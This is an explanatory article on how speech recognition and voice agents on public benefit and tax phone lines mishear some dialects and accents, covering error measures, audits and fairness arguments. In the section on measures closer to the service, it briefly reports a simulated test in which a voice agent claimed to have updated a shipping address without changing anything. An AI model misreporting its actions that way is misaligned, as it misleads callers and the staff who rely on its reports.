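# Dialect and Accent Disparities in Speech AI for Public Services

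## How an automated phone line understands a caller

Dialect and accent disparities in speech AI are differences in how well software understands people who speak the same language in different ways. The software includes speech recognition, which turns live or recorded speech into text, and voice agents, which rely on speech recognition to talk with callers and can answer questions, route calls or change records. Benefits offices, licensing agencies and councils now use voice agents on phone lines that clerks or keypad menus used to handle. Researchers have measured higher error rates for some groups of speakers than for others, and on a public service line an error can keep a caller from getting a payment.

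### One call, from first word to outcome

Jean Ackroyd, a fictional caller, is 74 and lives in Eccleshill, a district of Bradford in the north of England. She receives Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, and rings to report that this week's payment has not arrived. Her call roughly follows the order that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) set out in *Conversational Platform*, its 2025 public record of a real benefits line.

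Her voice reaches the line as telephone audio, and every later stage works only from that audio. A conventional phone connection carries only frequencies below about 4,000 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that limit, which is why people spelling a surname over the phone say "F for Freddie". Real calls lose even more of the sound. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents with simulated callers, reproduces these losses by adding street noise, a barking dog, dropped fragments of sound and the muffling of a handset that has drifted from the mouth.

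The line plays the question, "What are you calling about today?" Jean, a caller, answers, "Me Pension Credit's not come. It were due Tuesday." Software has to judge when she has finished, and a long pause for breath can end her turn early. The recogniser then converts the sound into text. If its only error is to transcribe "not come" as "now come", that small change in sound turns her report of a missing payment into a report that the payment has arrived.

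A second component sorts the text into an intent, or reason for the call. Staff draw up the list of intents in advance, such as missed payment, change of address and progress of a claim. *Contact Centre Natural Language IVR* (2026) describes how the automated phone menu, or IVR, at the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) does this. The system compares the caller's words with the wording it expects for each intent, and transfers the call to an adviser if no match is good enough. Systems of this kind usually rely on a confidence score, which the system calculates to estimate how likely a transcript or classification is to be right. This safeguard works best when the transcript is gibberish. A classifier may give a high score to a wrong transcript that makes sense, such as "My Pension Credit's now come".

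Even when the system correctly identifies what the caller wants, it still has to establish who is calling. It must capture caller details, such as names, postcodes and dates of birth, exactly. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) includes a real transcript in which "Eccleshill" came out as "a cool little". On the DWP line, the voice agent asks a security question and passes the answer to a separate identity system, which returns a yes or a no. A mistranscribed answer from Jean would therefore look the same as a wrong answer from an impostor. Asking her to spell it helps, but as Ray and colleagues point out, the agent must then transcribe the letters correctly and combine them with what she said earlier, and it can fail at either step.

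The line may then read out a payment date, send a link, or pass Jean to an adviser with a label giving the reason for her call. The industry term for sending her to a website, message or automated answer instead of a member of staff is "deflection". If her business is unfinished, the line repeats the cycle of prompt, recognition and classification until the call ends or is transferred.

Routing matters even though the platform does not decide who is entitled to benefit. DWP stresses that the platform takes no decisions, but it also lists the risk that a misunderstood caller will get the wrong information or reach the wrong team. Jean could reach an adviser who can trace payments and already knows why she is calling or, if she is misunderstood, she could hear only the date of her next payment before the call ends.

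### Keypad, chain and direct audio

A caller's accent does not affect the older keypad menu, because each key sends its own pair of tones, whoever presses it. Errors arise when callers choose the wrong option. DVLA's old menus often had four or five options at each of three or four levels, or 64 to 625 end points if every branch were full. Callers had to remember the options and guess which heading covered their problem, and DVLA judged the routing poor. Such menus were hard to use for people with failing memory or unsteady hands, so a fair comparison has to count the callers who could not use them as well as those who cannot use speech recognition now.

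Most voice agents on automated phone lines are chains of separate components. *ChipChat* (2025), which presents one such system, lists the usual ones: speech recognition, language understanding, planning, response generation, and speech synthesis. Simpler lines use a classifier and recorded prompts. Newer ones use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, between speech recognition and speech synthesis. DVLA's line is a hybrid, since a Google language model interprets the caller but staff wrote every reply.

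In a basic chain, each component passes on only its output. Once Jean's speech has become text, later components can't check the sound to find out whether she said "not" or "now". A language model can sometimes correct the error from context, since people calling a benefits office are more likely to report that their money has not come than that it has now come. It can also turn a garbled phrase into one that is fluent but wrong. A caller with poor hearing may also mishear the synthetic voice and answer the wrong question.

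Newer models take in audio directly, without a separate transcript, so tone, emphasis and hesitation remain available to the part of the system that works out a reply. They can still make transcription errors. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) examined two such models and found that the words of a transcript form inside them. One of them, Ultravox, and a conventional chain with the same language model both turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and gave the same wrong city. The other model differed more from its chain, so the resemblance varies by model. A buyer should still expect accent trouble from a system sold as "direct audio", and should ask what record it leaves, since an auditor tracing a fault in a chain would look first at the transcript.

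### Dialect and accent

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. It may be regional or social, or come from another language the speaker knows. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) gives Scottish English as an example of a dialect and Standard Scottish English as an example of an accent. Everyone has both, including newsreaders. The difference matters on a phone line because pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary tend to cause problems at different stages.

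Pronunciation causes errors at the first stage, the recogniser. Many Bradford speakers shorten "the" so much that "sit in the park" sounds close to "sit in park". Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features*, link errors in one Bradford man's transcript to this habit and to his vowels, which hold one steady sound where a southern speaker's would glide between two.

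Non-standard grammar can cause errors in both transcription and interpretation. In Government Transformation's *New research tackles accent bias in public service AI*, Chris Montgomery, a dialectologist at the University of Sheffield, assigns pronunciation and rhythm to the transcription stage, and colloquial phrasing and non-standard grammar to the interpretation stage. This division is useful but a little too simple. Harrington and colleagues describe a speaker who said "I were like" and whose transcript read "I don't like". Transcription had removed the dialect's past tense and added a negative before any interpreting component received the text.

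An automated phone line can transcribe every word correctly and still misunderstand a caller whose dialect uses a word differently. In Scotland and Ireland, for example, "messages" can mean shopping. A caller in Glasgow who says "I've no money for my messages" is reporting hardship, but an intent classifier trained only on examples from elsewhere might send her to help with text alerts.

### How a recogniser learns from recordings

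Developers do not write rules of English into a modern recogniser. They collect recordings, pair each with a written transcript, and run a procedure that adjusts the software until its output comes close to the transcripts. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe a common design. The software takes a slice of sound every hundredth of a second and turns it into numbers that record how much energy lies in each band of frequencies. It then produces text piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends both on the sound and on the text so far. For audio X and pieces of text y₁ to yₙ:

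P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

During training, the model assigns a probability to each piece of the correct transcript, and the penalty for that piece is the negative logarithm of its probability. The penalty is close to zero when the probability is near one and large when the probability is low. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the total penalty.

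Because that total is a sum over all the recordings, common speech dominates it. If a dialect supplies one hour in every thousand, doing badly on that hour barely raises the total, so the model is adjusted almost entirely to fit the other 999. A large dataset does not guarantee enough speech from each dialect. Version 2 of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, but a buyer in Bradford cannot tell from that figure how much of it resembled local speech. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) starts from the concern that speech datasets contain less speech from some UK regions than from others.

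The "text so far" in the formula causes a further difficulty. It gives the recogniser a built-in guess at likely wording, and developers can strengthen the guess with a separate language model that has learned from writing alone. Leaving aside a correction for length, such a system ranks candidate sentences by

log P(text | audio) + λ log P(text)

where λ sets how much the usual wording counts. Some made-up figures show the effect. Say the sound supports "I were" three times as strongly as "I don't", while "I don't" is 200 times as common in the written text. With λ at 1, "I don't" wins by 200 to 3, or about 67 to one. The sound favoured what the speaker actually said, and the transcript still came out wrong. Dialect grammar suffers doubly here, since people write it down even less often than they speak it into a microphone.

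In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) state that recognition fails where a speaker's sounds, rhythm, words or grammar depart from the norms in the model. Someone who says "tes'" for "test" is following a regular pattern found in many varieties of English. A model whose training data rarely pairs this pronunciation with the full spelling has little basis for connecting the two.

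In *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation*, O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023) describe errors that recur among speakers who share an accent carried over from another language. Because these errors recur, further training can target them. Fine-tuning does this by continuing to train an existing model on speech from the people or setting it will serve.

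Some recognition failures have causes other than rarity in the training data. Wormald and Harrington argue that a system can recognise one neighbour much better than another with the same accent, because broken-off words and slack articulation give it less sound to work from. One caller's bad experience is therefore weak evidence of how well the system handles a dialect.

### Why a public line differs from a shop's

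A shopper who cannot get past a retailer's phone line can buy elsewhere, and the lost sale gives the retailer a reason to find out what went wrong. Jean has no other benefits office to call. If she gives up, the department loses no revenue and may even mistake her silence for reduced demand.

The callers are different too. DWP handles the State Pension, working-age benefits and disability benefits for about 20 million people, according to Think Digital Partners' *DWP goes shopping for AI to handle benefit calls* (2026), and many of them receive these benefits because they are old, ill or disabled. Pensioners on low incomes were among the early callers chosen for the spoken question. PublicTechnology's *DWP Pension Credit helpline to deploy voice recognition* (2025) reported the plan to replace that helpline's menu with a question asking callers why they are calling. Age and illness can alter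 a voice and make it harder to repeat oneself, follow a long prompt or start again after a dropped call.

The website is not always an alternative either. Some callers cannot use it, and sometimes nobody can, as when a cyber-attack disrupted DWP's online services at the end of 2026 (Young, 2026, *DWP cyber attack prompts warning over scam texts to claimants*).

The harm from a failed call depends on what the caller needed. A shop's mistake usually means a late parcel or a refund to chase, but on a public line the caller can lose the week's food money or a hospital appointment. Montgomery adds that this harm may fall on people who already face prejudice, because the varieties of English that human listeners judge unfairly may also have the least speech in the training data. An automated line would then reproduce the old unequal treatment without anyone intending it.

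## Choosing what to measure

An automated phone line can fail a caller at the speech recogniser, the classifier, the identity check or the handover to staff, and a score for one of these stages is little help in judging the others. The most common score measures only the recogniser.

### Word error rate

To calculate word error rate, a person first writes down exactly what the speaker said. A program then finds the smallest number of changes that would turn this reference into the software's transcript. It counts substitutions (S), where a wrong word replaces the right one, deletions (D), where a word is missing, and insertions (I), where the software has added a word. If the speaker said N words,

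word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate can give the more useful of two transcripts the worse score. For example, a caller might say "I have not been paid my housing benefit", which has eight words. If the recogniser omits only "not", the error rate is 1/8, or 12.5%, but the transcript now means that the caller has been paid. If it outputs "I have not been paid my house benefits", the two substitutions give an error rate of 25%, yet any adviser would understand the caller.

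Word error rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser may transcribe a cough or a television as words the caller never said. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) found a few speakers whose average rate was above 100%.

Dialect can also lead to errors in the reference transcript. If a speaker says "It were due Tuesday" and the typist changes it to "It was due Tuesday", a recogniser that wrote the speaker's exact words loses marks, while one that standardised the grammar gets full marks. Typists therefore need an instruction to write what they hear, and a rule for harmless variants such as "£50" and "fifty pounds".

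Researchers have long known that word error rate doesn't account for meaning. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) traces this criticism back to 2003 and notes that the ranking of systems can change with the measure. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) points out that a lower word error rate also doesn't guarantee better results in the tasks that use the transcript. A buyer who compares two products on word error rate alone could choose the one that serves callers worse.

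Several newer measures try to score meaning. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) describes some that convert the transcript and the correct sentence into lists of numbers and compare them. It also describes Meaning Error Rate, which weights each error by its effect on meaning in a particular field. Similarity scores need care on a benefits line because "I have been paid" and "I have not been paid" share most of their words and can be rated as close in meaning. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) proposes a blunter test of whether the transcript keeps enough meaning for the system to do what the speaker wanted. A transcript that loses "not" fails this test, but one with "house benefits" in place of "housing benefits" passes. The drawback is that a person or a language model has to judge how much meaning is enough.

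### Measures closer to the service

Caller details need a stricter measure, such as the share that the system captures without error. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) contrasts two mistranscriptions of "Patrick", as "Patricia" and as "playing". Each is one substitution, but the paper treats "Patricia" as the milder error because it is still a name. Both errors fail an identity check, and "Patricia" is harder to spot.

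Small gaps in accuracy between groups grow when whole postcodes are counted instead of single characters. Suppose the software gets each character of a seven-character postcode right 98% of the time for one group and 95% for another, and its errors are independent. It then captures 87% of whole postcodes (0.98⁷) for the first group and 70% (0.95⁷) for the second, so a gap of three percentage points becomes 17. However, this count leaves out callers who never reached the postcode question.

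To find the rate of wrong intents, a person listens to a sample of calls and compares the real reason for each with the one the system recorded. A common mistake is to leave out the calls the system couldn't classify. If it can't classify 50 of 100 callers from a group and classifies 48 of the other 50 correctly, an operator who makes this mistake can report 96% accuracy even though the software sent fewer than half the group to the right place. Callers whose intent was recorded correctly may still not have got the help they needed.

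Counting how often the line asks callers to repeat themselves captures callers' effort, which the earlier measures leave out. But it misses any mishearing that the line accepts at the first attempt, such as "My Pension Credit's now come".

The number of transfers means little without a record of where callers ended up and how long it took. A quick transfer to the right adviser helps a caller whom the software can't understand, but a transfer to the wrong team after four attempts is a failure. A manager can also cut transfers by making staff harder to reach.

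An agency that uses abandoned calls as a sign of trouble has to decide what counts as abandonment. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) received about 94 million calls on its national number in the 2025 financial year. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), automation handled 35 million of them, staff handled 33 million, callers abandoned 23 million, and 3 million got a busy message. SSA counted a caller as abandoning the automated menu only if they hung up without giving a response or completing a task. A caller who says why they are calling, gets the wrong information and hangs up falls outside that definition. That call could well be counted among the 35 million "handled", along with calls from people who got what they wanted. So could a call from someone sent to a website they can't use.

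Martin O'Malley, a former head of SSA, makes the same complaint in The Senior Citizens League's *Social Security Announces Service Improvements, But Questions Remain*. He suggests that the agency counts a call as answered even if the caller "gets run around the barn three times by a chatbot" and is then cut off, but he is a critic of the agency and gives no count of such calls. The inspector general found SSA's published figures accurate, but the auditors tested them by recalculating them from the agency's own data, which can't show whether the definitions suit callers. Although 87% of the callers who responded to SSA's survey said the agency had resolved their issue at first contact, the survey doesn't help much here because SSA didn't offer it to people who dealt only with automation, about half of everyone it counted as served.

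At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the problem was the formula used to measure phone service. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), from an independent office inside the IRS, gives a "level of service" of 60% on the main account lines in a year when only 26% of callers spoke to an employee. The calculation left out about 27 million calls that went to voice bots and 11 million from people who hung up before joining a queue. A newer version adds "voicebot completions" to both the numerator and the denominator. In a hypothetical case where staff answer 60 calls and lose 40, the rate is 60%. Adding 100 voicebot completions raises it to 80% (160 out of 200), though staff have answered no more calls and nobody has checked what the bot completed.

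The IRS replaced the level of service measure on those lines in January 2026 and planned to introduce a broader response rate later that year. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service replied that any new measure must establish whether the agency resolved the caller's issue, not only whether the caller reached a person or a bot. The IRS also admitted there that when a call to staff cuts off, it can't reliably tell whether the caller, the employee or a fault ended it.

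Task completion is a closer measure of whether callers got what they wanted, and the best evidence of it is the record that the call should have changed. After each simulated call, Ray and colleagues compare the customer database with what it should contain. In one call, the voice agent said it had updated a shipping address but had changed nothing. A grader who read only the transcript would have passed that call. The simulated callers have perfect memories and more patience than real ones, so the test leaves out many people who would have given up.

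Many public calls change no record, though. Someone who asks when her payment is due needs a correct date, and checking that she got one means listening to the call. Auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) did this with 200 recorded calls to two IRS lines. Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service* reports that 52 of the callers, or 26%, did not get good service. That total included long holds and rudeness as well as wrong answers. An agency should collect such a figure for its staff before it brings in a voice agent, so that it can compare the voice agent fairly with its current clerks.

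Jean rang because her money had not arrived, so the final test is whether it arrives. An agency can check a few days later whether the payment went out and whether she had to ring again. The IRS was developing a measure of issues resolved at first contact when TIGTA (2025) examined its phone figures, though only for calls that staff answered. Counting repeat calls alone is misleading, because callers who have given up make none. Case records are a worse problem, because if the system misheard Jean's date of birth, she never passed the identity check and her call may not be linked to any case. The follow-up then misses the people the agency most needs to find, unless the agency traces them by phone number or rings back a sample of callers.

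### How an average hides a group

Suppose a phone line takes a million calls a month and 97% of them succeed. (DWP has published a 97% figure for its own line.) A tenth of the callers speak in a way the system handles badly, and 12% of their calls fail, compared with 2% of everyone else's.

100,000 × 12% = 12,000 failures

900,000 × 2% = 18,000 failures

The total is 30,000 failures a month, or 3% of calls, which is consistent with the headline figure. But 10% of callers experience 40% of those failures. The average can rise while this group's service gets worse. If an update cuts the majority's failure rate to 1% but raises the other group's to 15%, monthly failures drop to 24,000 and the headline figure rises to 97.6%.

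An average within a group can also mislead. Herron and colleagues recommend calculating each speaker's error rate, then averaging across speakers. If one speaker supplies 90 recordings with a 5% error rate and another supplies 10 with a 45% error rate, the average is 9% by recording but 25% by speaker. On a phone line, an imbalance in recordings is unlikely to be random, because a caller who hangs up after two misheard answers leaves less audio than one who finishes.

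An audit's findings also depend on how it groups speakers. Herron and colleagues ran three recognisers on Fair-speech, a collection of spoken commands from 593 paid speakers. Overall, the software made about twice as many errors on men as on women, but this gap stopped being consistent when the researchers compared groups that matched on every other recorded trait. The software also did slightly worse on native English speakers than on the average speaker. Splitting the native speakers by ethnicity revealed a disparity that the broad label had hidden, with all three recognisers doing worse on Black native speakers than on any other group. Finer groups contain fewer people, which limits how finely an audit can divide speakers.

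Two of their precautions need rethinking for a public line. They removed speakers with extreme error rates because one unusual voice can distort the result for a small group. That makes sense for estimating the effect of an accent, but an agency that did the same would exclude the callers who have the most difficulty. They also recommend comparing groups with similar background noise and wording, which isolates the effect of the voice. But if poorer callers ring from old handsets in noisy rooms, adjusting for noise hides a disadvantage they still have on every call. Giving everyone the same script similarly hides errors caused by dialect grammar. An auditor needs the adjusted comparison to find the cause of a gap, but also needs the unadjusted one to identify the callers the system serves badly.

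### Difference or ratio

On the imaginary line above, the two groups fail 12% and 2% of the time. The gap in failure rates is ten percentage points, or a ratio of six to one. The success rates, 88% and 98%, also differ by ten points, but their ratio is about 0.9. The first group is therefore six times as likely to fail and 90% as likely to succeed, and a vendor has reason to publish the second figure because it makes the gap look smaller.

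Difference and ratio can also disagree about whether a gap is closing. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a Dutch recogniser on adult speech. They then trained it again with altered copies of the recordings added, some faster or slower and some with parts of the sound masked. The word error rates for speech read aloud were:

| Training | Children | Adults | Difference | Ratio |
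|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 41.6% | 9.5% | 32.1 points | 4.4 |
| With altered copies | 35.0% | 6.9% | 28.1 points | 5.1 |

The children's error rate fell by 6.6 percentage points and the adults' by 2.6, so the difference between the groups shrank. But the adults' rate fell by a larger proportion, 27% against 16%, so the ratio grew. Age probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the adult recordings were of broadcast news and the children's came from another collection, but whatever the cause, the difference shrank while the ratio grew.

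Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure, with the best-served group as the reference. It shows when progress has mostly gone to people who already had good service. The difference in failure rates is more useful for judging harm on a public phone line, because multiplying it by the number of calls gives the number of extra failures. A difference of ten percentage points on 100,000 calls a month is 10,000 extra failures a month. Ratios also become unstable when errors are rare. Failure rates of 0.5% and 0.1% give a ratio of five, but the difference is four calls in a thousand.

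With more than two groups, an auditor can report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, which *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) lists as the maximal performance gap. As the number of small groups grows, more of that gap may be due to chance. Whatever summary an agency prefers, it should publish each group's rate so that anyone can calculate the other summaries.

### When a gap is unfair

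A large accuracy gap does not always make clear who has been wronged, or how. Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that persistent misrecognition is a wrong in itself, apart from any inaccuracy or lost service. They regard sorting sounds into words, which every recogniser does, as morally neutral, but think it becomes harmful discrimination when the errors keep falling on people whose speech already attracts contempt. Their example is a system with 95% accuracy for standard dialects and 70% for African American Vernacular English. They consider such a gap disrespectful if it persists, even if nobody intends it, because it implies that some voices are less worth understanding. They add that accent is part of a person's identity, so telling callers to "just speak more clearly" asks them to change part of who they are.

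The main reply is that a service should equalise outcomes. A benefits line exists to get people their money, so a misheard word matters only if it affects what happens to the caller's claim. Two groups can have equal word error rates but unequal outcomes if one group's errors fall on "the" and the other's on "not". The National Taxpayer Advocate takes a practical version of this view, arguing that taxpayers judge the IRS by prompt refunds and resolved problems and care little about its internal measures.

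Choi and Choi argue that equal task completion can hide unequal effort. Two people may both order a pizza by voice, one in 30 seconds and the other after three minutes of repeating himself. Choi and Choi call this extra time "temporal taxation" and estimate it at two to three minutes on a five-minute call. They based the estimate on an unmeasured assumption that each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to correct.

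Someone who cares about outcomes can accept most of this by treating time as part of the outcome, but the agency then has to count all the time callers spend waiting. SSA's average waiting time includes a zero for anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback, although the SSA Office of the Inspector General found that callers waited an average of 109 minutes for the callback.

Some disagreement remains. Suppose Jean learns to put on a telephone voice, stops saying "me" for "my" and "were" for "was", and now gets the same outcome as a newsreader in the same time. On the outcomes view there is nothing left to fix, but on Choi and Choi's view she is still doing work that the newsreader doesn't have to do, because the agency bought software that can't cope with Bradford speech.

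Their argument is weakest on who is being disrespectful, since software has no attitude to Jean. The charge of disrespect fits an agency that knows about a gap and could narrow it but doesn't. It fits much less well when the agency has only just discovered the gap or when no available system could close it, though the agency still owes those callers another way to reach the service.

The outcomes view has its own problem, which philosophers call levelling down. Raising the majority's failure rate from 2% to 12% would eliminate the gap on the imaginary line, but it would also increase failures from 30,000 to 120,000 a month. A sensible target therefore sets a maximum failure rate for every group as well as a limit on the gap.

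An agency that runs a phone line for pension payments should first measure how often calls fail for each group, then how long they take, and use word error rate mainly to find where calls go wrong. A gap in recognition accuracy still matters when groups complete calls at equal rates, because callers who succeed only by repeating themselves are more likely to fail when the line is noisy or the prompt changes.

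## Which callers are misheard: dialect and accent

Researchers still use *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) as a reference point. The audit tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers.

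The team cut the interviews into pieces of 5 to 50 seconds and selected 2,141 from Black speakers and 2,141 from white speakers, matched for the speakers' age and gender and the length of the pieces. All five systems made more errors on the Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 45% and 23%. The error rate exceeded 50% on 23% of the Black speakers' pieces, but on only 1.6% of the white speakers'.

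The errors followed dialect more closely than race. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own regular pronunciation and grammar, and they use its features to very different degrees. A linguist counted those features in 150 of the pieces. Speakers in Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina, used about 19 per hundred words, those in Washington, DC, about 9, and those in Rochester, New York, about 5. Median error rates fell in the same order, from 38% to 31% to 20%. Rochester's rate was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento, California.

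### The identical-phrase test

Recognisers of that period usually had an acoustic model for the sound and a separate language model for the wording. Koenecke and colleagues wanted to know which caused the gap. They couldn't inspect the commercial systems, so they ruled out explanations one at a time.

They first made a minimum estimate of each system's vocabulary by listing every word it had produced for any speaker. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words the Black speakers said and 98.6% of the words the white speakers said, so missing vocabulary could not explain the gap.

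Next they tested how predictable the speakers' wording was, using public language models as stand-ins for the vendors' own. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that could reasonably come next, so a lower figure means more predictable wording. With GPT-2, perplexity averaged 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers. The Black speakers' wording was slightly easier to predict, partly because they used fewer different words.

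Finally, the researchers searched the transcripts for phrases of five to eight words that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the". They found 206 matches. Because the words were identical, vocabulary and grammar within the phrase could not explain a difference in errors. Apple's system still had error rates of 28% for Black speakers and 12% for white speakers, and Microsoft's had 13% and 7%. Across the five systems, the averages were about 19% and 10%. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the acoustic models, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech from Black Americans.

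The test is good evidence that sound alone can double the error rate, but it can't rule out grammar as another cause. A phrase that both groups say word for word is unlikely to contain grammar that only one of them uses. In a separate check on such grammar, GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". The gap in error rates was also smaller on the matched phrases, at about 10 percentage points instead of 16, although the ratio was still about two to one.

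Differences in sound can also come from the recording. The Black speakers' interviews came from the eastern United States and the white speakers' from California, through separate projects, and the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape. Tape can't explain the high error rate in Washington, where the interviewers used digital equipment, but differences in region and recording may still account for part of the gap.

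### The Pacific Northwest audit

A later audit held region, recording and wording much more constant. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 16 long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups, who all read words aloud in the frame "write ___ today". The paper was published in October 2025, but the team tested the commercial systems in 2022, so its results describe products that are now about four years old.

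| System | Caucasian American | African American | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

The Yakama are a Native American people of Washington State, and "ChicanX" is the audit's term for Mexican Americans. Error rates varied widely between vendors, which the means don't show. IBM's system had the same error rate for Caucasian and African American speakers, and Amazon's rates for those groups were only two percentage points apart. ChicanX speakers have the highest mean only because IBM's error rate for them was 35%. Without IBM, the means for Yakama, ChicanX and African American speakers are all between 19% and 20%, compared with 12% for Caucasian Americans.

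With only four speakers in a group, one unusual voice can move the group's error rate by several points. The audit's tables are also inconsistent about group sizes, since one lists three African American and five Yakama speakers. Its evidence that African American speakers are misheard more often is useful mainly because it agrees, under more tightly controlled conditions, with the much larger Stanford audit.

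Scott and colleagues go further and name particular vowels, such as those in "cot" and "caught", as the main cause. Some Americans pronounce these two words alike. Their counts are too small to support this claim. Only 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's system made on the African American speakers coincided with any of the three features the paper tabulates. The Caucasian speakers also pronounced "cot" and "caught" differently almost as often as the African American speakers did.

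### African American speech and current models

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models in wide use in early 2026 on the Fair-speech commands, which Herron and colleagues also used. All nine models had higher error rates for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The table leaves out the oldest model, which had error rates above 25% for every group. The last two columns show differences and ratios calculated from the published rates.

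| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 points | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 points | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 points | 2.4 |
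| Granite Speech 2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 points | 1.3 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |

Black callers would get fewer errors from Qwen3-ASR 1.7B than from Whisper large-v3, even though Qwen's error rate for them is three times its rate for White callers. Qwen's gap is wider because White callers would gain even more from it. Whisper's gap is small enough to be due to chance, so a buyer who looked only at the gap would choose Whisper. On a public line, a lower error rate for Black callers is a better reason to choose a model than a smaller gap, although a threefold gap would still need attention.

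Whisper's near-equality stems, oddly, from its high error rate on white speakers. Its large model made almost three times as many errors on them as on Asian speakers, whose error rate was 3.3%. Something in the white speakers' recordings was harder for Whisper than for the Qwen models. Age may be part of the reason, because speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate with Whisper large-v3 and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B.

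Ginjala and colleagues conclude that building a large language model into a recogniser does not worsen racial gaps. They base this on the ratio between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups. When Black and white speakers are compared instead, three of the five models with a built-in language model have larger ratios than any version of Whisper. The models also differ in their training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the language model, and a buyer can't assume from this study that newer designs are fairer.

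These rates are for short commands, and conversation is harder to transcribe. Mojarad and Tang ran five older or smaller models on interviews with African American speakers and measured error rates between 28.5% and 56.4%. They had selected stretches of speech where particular dialect features could appear, and they had no white comparison group, so the figures can't show a racial gap. But people explaining a problem to a benefits office may sound more like those interviewees than like someone reading out a command.

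### British and Irish accents

The most recent British figures come from the bank NatWest. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, asked 90 people to record scripted questions about their spending and to describe their own accents. They tested eleven model set-ups on the clean recordings and on versions with simulated noise, echo, competing voices and telephone sound. The table gives the word error rates for five of the set-ups, averaged over all conditions.

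| Model | Southern English | Scottish | Other British | Non-British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, whole recording | 11.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, one second at a time | 12.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Cohere | 15.8% | 14.8% | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Whisper Turbo | 18.2% | 16.1% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Nemotron Streaming | 17.4% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 18.1% |

Most of the gaps are small. In eight of the eleven set-ups the Scottish speakers had a lower error rate than the southern English speakers, contrary to the usual expectation that southern English voices do best. The "other British" group had the highest error rate in eight set-ups, but it combines about 20 speakers from Northern Ireland, Wales, Manchester, Yorkshire and the Midlands, so it may hide a larger gap for one of those accents.

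Qwen3-ASR's error rate for Scottish speakers almost doubled when the model received the sound one second at a time instead of as a complete recording, while the other groups' rates rose by one to three points. Haq and colleagues attribute accent gaps to training data rather than model design, but the training data was the same in both tests. A phone line has to transcribe people while they are still talking, so a supplier's accuracy figures for complete recordings may miss this kind of failure.

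The NatWest speakers read from a script, so none of them could say "It were due Tuesday" or use a local word. This may be why the Scottish results look better than those in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, where Whisper large-v3 made more errors on speech from north-east and south-east Scotland than on a standard set of recordings, for which its error rate was 3.64%. Whisper may have been trained on the standard recordings, which would weaken that comparison.

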